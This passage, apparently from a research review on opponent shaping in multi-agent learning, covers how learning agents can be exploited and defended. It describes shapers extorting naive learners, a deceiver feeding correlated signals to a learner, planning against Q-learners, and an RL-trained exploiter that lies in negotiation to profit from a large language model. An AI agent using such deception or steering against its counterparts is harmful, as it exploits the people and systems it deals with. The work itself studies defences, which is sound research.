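In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection earns each agent 1, so the learner earned about 0.9 less per round than it would have by always defecting. The shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. It earned at least 3.95 whether the learner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner the extra record of past outcomes did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from how it trained.

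In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so there are no gains from cooperation. An agent that chooses at random gets 0 on average, but the learner became so predictable that it lost almost every round. In chicken, the shaper drove straight and trained its partner to swerve.

Shaping can also help a learner. In stag hunt, hunting the stag earns a high reward only if both agents do it, and naive pairs usually chose the safer hare. The shaper led its partner to hunt the stag with it. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma to make mutual cooperation its best outcome, and the learner's average then rose to 2.86. The effect on the learner therefore depends on what the shaper gains from the learner's cooperation.

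These experiments used one small model that chose between two moves by producing a single token. Agents that can negotiate in ordinary language might be easier or harder to shape. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't measure how quickly the learner would recover if it kept updating.

More players make shaping harder. Souly and colleagues tested Shaper with two to four naive learners in four games. It exploited its partners in every three-player game but had mixed success in larger groups.

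### Shaping in return

An agent that can shape its partner's learning can make exploitation unprofitable. A LOLA agent earns −1.04 per round against another LOLA agent, more than the −1.28 it earns against a naive learner. Foerster and colleagues built a second-order version that correctly assumes its partner is using LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17 and its partner −1.14, so predicting its partner more accurately did not help it.

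That result covers only gradient-based methods that look a short way ahead. Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary using a broader search might exploit LOLA, and M-FOS later exploited it. LOLA's model of its partner is wrong when the partner plans over LOLA's whole learning process.

Two M-FOS agents can learn to cooperate if they train by shaping each other. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* distinguishes this from training against naive learners, which usually teaches M-FOS to exploit them. A shaper trained only against naive learners will therefore probably exploit other naive learners it meets, and this training gives little evidence of how it will fare against another shaper.

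Cooperation between shapers is also fragile in groups. Souly and colleagues tested shapers in a stag hunt and a game about preserving a common resource, where an agent benefits from cooperating only if enough others do too. In three-player versions of these games, two shapers coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but coordination failed with more shapers or more players. In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the agents were shapers. When most were, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that total reward fell.

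LOLA requires its partner's reward function, learning rule and parameters, though it can estimate the parameters from the partner's actions. In Coins, LOLA agents with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that estimated them did so about 60% of the time. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* points out that LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters. M-FOS avoids this calculation but requires many practice runs with suitable partners.

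### Refusing to adapt to an extortioner

An extortioner gains because its partner adapts to it. If the partner instead keeps a suitable fixed policy and the extortioner learns, the extortioner can improve its payoff only by becoming fairer. Game theorists call such fixed policies unbending.

Generous tit-for-tat can have this property. Suppose Y always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in five, so its reciprocity is $r = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Let $p$ be the probability that X cooperates after Y cooperated, and let X always defect after a defection. Y then cooperates in a share $0.2/(1 - 0.8p)$ of rounds, and X's long-run gain over mutual defection is

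$$\frac{0.2\,(2-p)}{1 - 0.8\,p}$$

This rises with $p$. More generally, X gains from becoming fairer whenever Y's reciprocity is above 1/2, the same threshold above which cooperation is worthwhile for an ordinary learner. The table compares Y with a partner that adapts by always cooperating. Each cell gives X's average reward, followed by its partner's.

| X returns cooperation | Partner adapts | Partner is unbending |
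|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | −0.60, −1.80 | −1.46, −1.92 |
| 80% of the time | −0.80, −1.40 | −1.33, −1.67 |
| Always | −1.00, −1.00 | −1.00, −1.00 |

X earns most against the adapting partner by being as greedy as it can without making that partner defect, whereas being fair earns it the most against the unbending partner.

While X returns cooperation 80% of the time, Y gets 0.27 less per round by refusing than by giving in. Once X becomes fair, Y gets 0.4 more per round than if it had given in. Refusing therefore raises Y's total payoff if X becomes fair within about the first 60% of the rounds they play together. If X never becomes fair, Y keeps losing 0.27 per round, and both agents do worse than if Y had accepted the unfair terms.

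Y can use this defence without knowing how the extortioner learns. It only needs to see X's last move and know how what a player gives up by cooperating compares with the benefit. The defence is easy to compute in a matrix game, but in a longer game Y needs a way to recognise cooperation, such as amTFT's estimates of a partner's gains. An agent with a fixed policy also cannot correct its own mistakes or adjust if the game changes.

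A designer could let an agent keep learning the game itself, such as how to collect apples or clean a river, while fixing how much it cooperates in response to others' cooperation. This protects only the fixed part, so an exploiter might still influence what the agent learns about the game.

### Regret and swap regret

Some learning rules limit an agent's losses whatever the other agent does. The limits concern regret, the amount the agent would have gained by playing the best single action in every round, with the other agent's moves unchanged. If the agent plays $a_t$ in round $t$, the other agent plays $b_t$, and $u$ is the agent's reward, its regret after $T$ rounds is

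$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\bigr]$$

Under a no-regret rule, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent earns on average at least the guaranteed value of the one-round game.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much the agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, and allows a different replacement for each action:

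$$\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[u(f(a_t), b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ assigns a replacement to each action, which can be the action itself.

An informed player's potential gain from a no-regret learner depends on the player's Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the other player choose its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in 2019 that, under mild assumptions, an informed player can secure essentially this value against any no-regret learner. It can earn more against some common no-regret rules, but essentially no more against a learner with no swap regret.

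A small game shows why the distinction matters. The informed player chooses A or B, and the learner chooses X, Y or Z. Each pair of rewards lists the informed player's first.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The informed player wants to play B while the learner plays Z. If the informed player commits to a strategy, the learner will choose Z only if A is at least as likely as B. The informed player then earns at most 0 from Z, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

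Now suppose the learner plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far, starting with X. Many no-regret rules behave roughly like this. The informed player plays A for 100 rounds and B for the next 100. The learner plays X until about ten rounds into the second half, when X's earlier advantage is gone. It then switches to Z, because Y's total is still far below zero after the rounds of A. The informed player earns 2 in each of the last 90 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

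The learner ends with a total of 0, and playing any single action throughout would not have earned it more, so it has no regret. But it would have gained 90 if it had played Y whenever it played Z. A rule that limits swap regret would correct this mistake. The problem only arises with three or more actions. With two, replacing one action with the other has the same effect as always playing the other, so a no-regret learner also has no swap regret.

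### What low regret does not protect

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating against the same move by the partner, so an agent's regret equals the number of times it has cooperated. A no-regret agent must eventually defect almost all the time, which protects it from extortion but gives up the gains from cooperation. Even against tit-for-tat, it eventually earns about −2 per round instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating. Regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, so it doesn't count the main benefit of cooperating with a partner that reciprocates.

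A designer could measure an agent's regret against whole policies instead of single moves. The iterated prisoner's dilemma has only 32 deterministic policies that depend on just the previous round, since each policy specifies an opening move and a response to each of four outcomes. A game such as Cleanup has far too many policies for a learning rule to keep a separate score for each.

An agent can also have no regret and still lose much of its reward to an informed player. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who use regret-minimizing agents to play for them. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If the owners report this cost truthfully to their agents, each firm produces 1/6 and earns a profit of 1/36.

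If the owner of firm 1 tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4, and firm 2's agent cuts its output to 1/8 in response. Firm 1's real profit rises to 1/32, its Stackelberg value, while firm 2's falls to 1/64, a loss of 44%. Firm 2's agent still has no regret, because 1/8 is its best response to a rival that produces 1/4. If both owners manipulate their agents this way, each firm earns 1/50, so retaliation leaves both worse off than if both had been honest.

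Low regret also allows some losses when payments stop. The lever-puller in the earlier example gained 0.5 per episode for 1,000 episodes. It could then lose that entire gain by pulling the lever unpaid for another 500 episodes, and still have no regret or swap regret compared with staying put.

These rules do not require a model of the other agent, so they are attractive when partners are unfamiliar. But the agent has to know, or estimate by exploring, what its other actions would have earned. The guarantees also assume that other agents cannot predict the agent's random choice in the current round.

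*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows how another agent can exploit a learner if this randomness leaks. The victim learns by making small random changes to its action, observing the resulting cost, and moving in directions that seem to reduce it. The deceiver receives a signal correlated with these changes and adjusts its own action accordingly. For example, when the victim tries a small increase, the deceiver might do something that lowers the victim's cost at the same moment. The victim then wrongly attributes the improvement to its own increase.

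The deceiver can work from a noisy or intermittent signal and never alters the victim's cost measurements. If it intercepts the signal only half the time, the deception's average effect halves. Tang and colleagues prove that in a class of games with a single equilibrium, moderate deception moves the agents towards a different stable outcome, which benefits the deceiver under further conditions. They suggest that the victim could act at a different time from the deceiver or add a random mask to its exploration, but leave a detailed study of defences to future work.

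### Controlling a Q-learner

Ordinary Q-learners lack these regret guarantees, and a well-informed opponent can predict their updates exactly. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) treats such a learner as a system to control. The learner keeps one value estimate per action. After each round, it moves the estimate for its chosen action 5% of the way towards the reward it received. The strategic agent knows this rule and the game's rewards, and sees every action, so it can keep its own copy of the learner's estimates and plan how its own moves will change them.

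In Arslantas and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, two Q-learners cooperated about 95% of the time. When a Q-learner faced a strategic agent instead, cooperation fell to 60%, because the agent got the learner to cooperate while defecting itself. The agent's average reward almost doubled, from 0.1041 to 0.2051.

With one strategic agent and two Q-learners, every agent's average rose from 0.1593 to 0.2396 when their interests agreed, but each Q-learner's average fell from 0.1470 to 0.0810 when their interests conflicted. In another three-player game, two agents had opposite interests and the third was always a Q-learner. The third agent earned 0.4280 when the other two were also Q-learners and 0.4875 when one of them was strategic, but it gained nothing further when both were strategic (0.4854).

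The attack needs more computation as the game grows. Arslantas and colleagues divided each value estimate into 100 intervals, which gives 10,000 combinations for a learner with two actions and 100 million for one with four. They used coarser intervals when there were two learners. A deep Q-network has too many parameters for this approach, although a shaper such as M-FOS might find a good attack without tracking them. Keeping the learning rule or past rewards private would make exact prediction harder, but it would not guarantee protection against an opponent that learns from behaviour.

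### Training language models with advantage alignment

Another option is to train an agent to reciprocate before it meets unfamiliar partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* does this with advantage alignment, a shaping method that avoids LOLA's derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in the same situation. Where an ordinary policy gradient would use agent 1's advantage $A^1_t$, advantage alignment uses

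$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well recent play has gone for agent 1. When it has gone well, the extra term reinforces actions that benefit the partner, and when it has gone badly, the term reinforces actions that harm the partner.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.9. If the sum is 1, the combined value is −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so the agent learns to cooperate more in that situation. If the sum is −1, the combined value is −2.8, so the agent learns to cooperate less. It can thus learn something like tit-for-tat without a game-specific rule.

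The experiments trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, on the prisoner's dilemma and two negotiation games. In Split No-Comm, agents divide hats, books and balls, knowing how much each item is worth to both of them. In Trust-and-Split, they divide coins that are worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. Neither knows at first which agent values the coins more, so they exchange messages, which may be false, before proposing a split. In both games, if the agents together ask for more than is available, they share the items in proportion to their requests.

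Ordinary reinforcement learning produced selfish agents in all three games, across several model families. The table gives average rewards per round over eight training runs. The first number in each pair is the reward for the agent named first.

| Agents | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and selfish agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
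| Two advantage-alignment agents | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage-alignment and selfish agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage-alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Against selfish agents, advantage alignment lost only 0.5 and 1.3 compared with being selfish too, and it gained much more when both agents used it. If every partner is either selfish or trained with advantage alignment, it is the better choice on these averages once about 2% of partners use it in Split No-Comm, or about 10% in Trust-and-Split. Although the agents were robust to exploitation, they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, as the last row shows.

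The researchers also trained exploiters against fixed agents in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, an exploiter began to profit from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. The exploiter sometimes lied about which agent valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted the resulting proposals. Exploiters trained in the same way against advantage-alignment agents learned to cooperate instead.

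Training was unreliable, however. Two of the eight runs ended with selfish agents. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed output. Without practice against earlier versions of itself, the agent's average in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, about the same as for selfish agents. Removing the shaping term produced selfish play in all three games.

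Advantage alignment requires the other agent's rewards during training but not afterwards. These are easy to obtain when an agent trains against copies of itself, but a self-interested partner may not reveal its rewards. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would need to estimate them or switch to another learning rule. The method uses only ordinary policy gradients, so it works with much larger networks than LOLA does.

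Advantage alignment also extends to larger groups by adding one shaping term for each other agent. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, applied this version to a simulation of five companies and three investors that face climate risk. They first made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, because the original settings did not create a clear social dilemma. Groups trained with advantage alignment then ended with more total wealth than those trained with ordinary policy gradients. This shows that the method can work with eight agents, but the comparison did not test them against an exploiter.

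The exploiters in Trust-and-Split faced agents with frozen parameters, so they could not steer those agents' updates. They were also ordinary learners that maximized their own rewards without planning around their partner's learning, as shapers do. The exploiters used to develop DUOS come closer to testing resistance to steering because they train against agents that are still learning, but doing this with a language model would take a great deal of compute.

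Freezing an agent's parameters after training does not prevent exploitation if the agent still adapts within a conversation or episode, as the extorted agent in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* did. Language-model agents adapt to their context in the same way, so an exploiter may need only a long enough interaction. Clearing the context between partners would limit how long this influence lasts, but would also erase the record the agent needs to recognise a returning exploiter.
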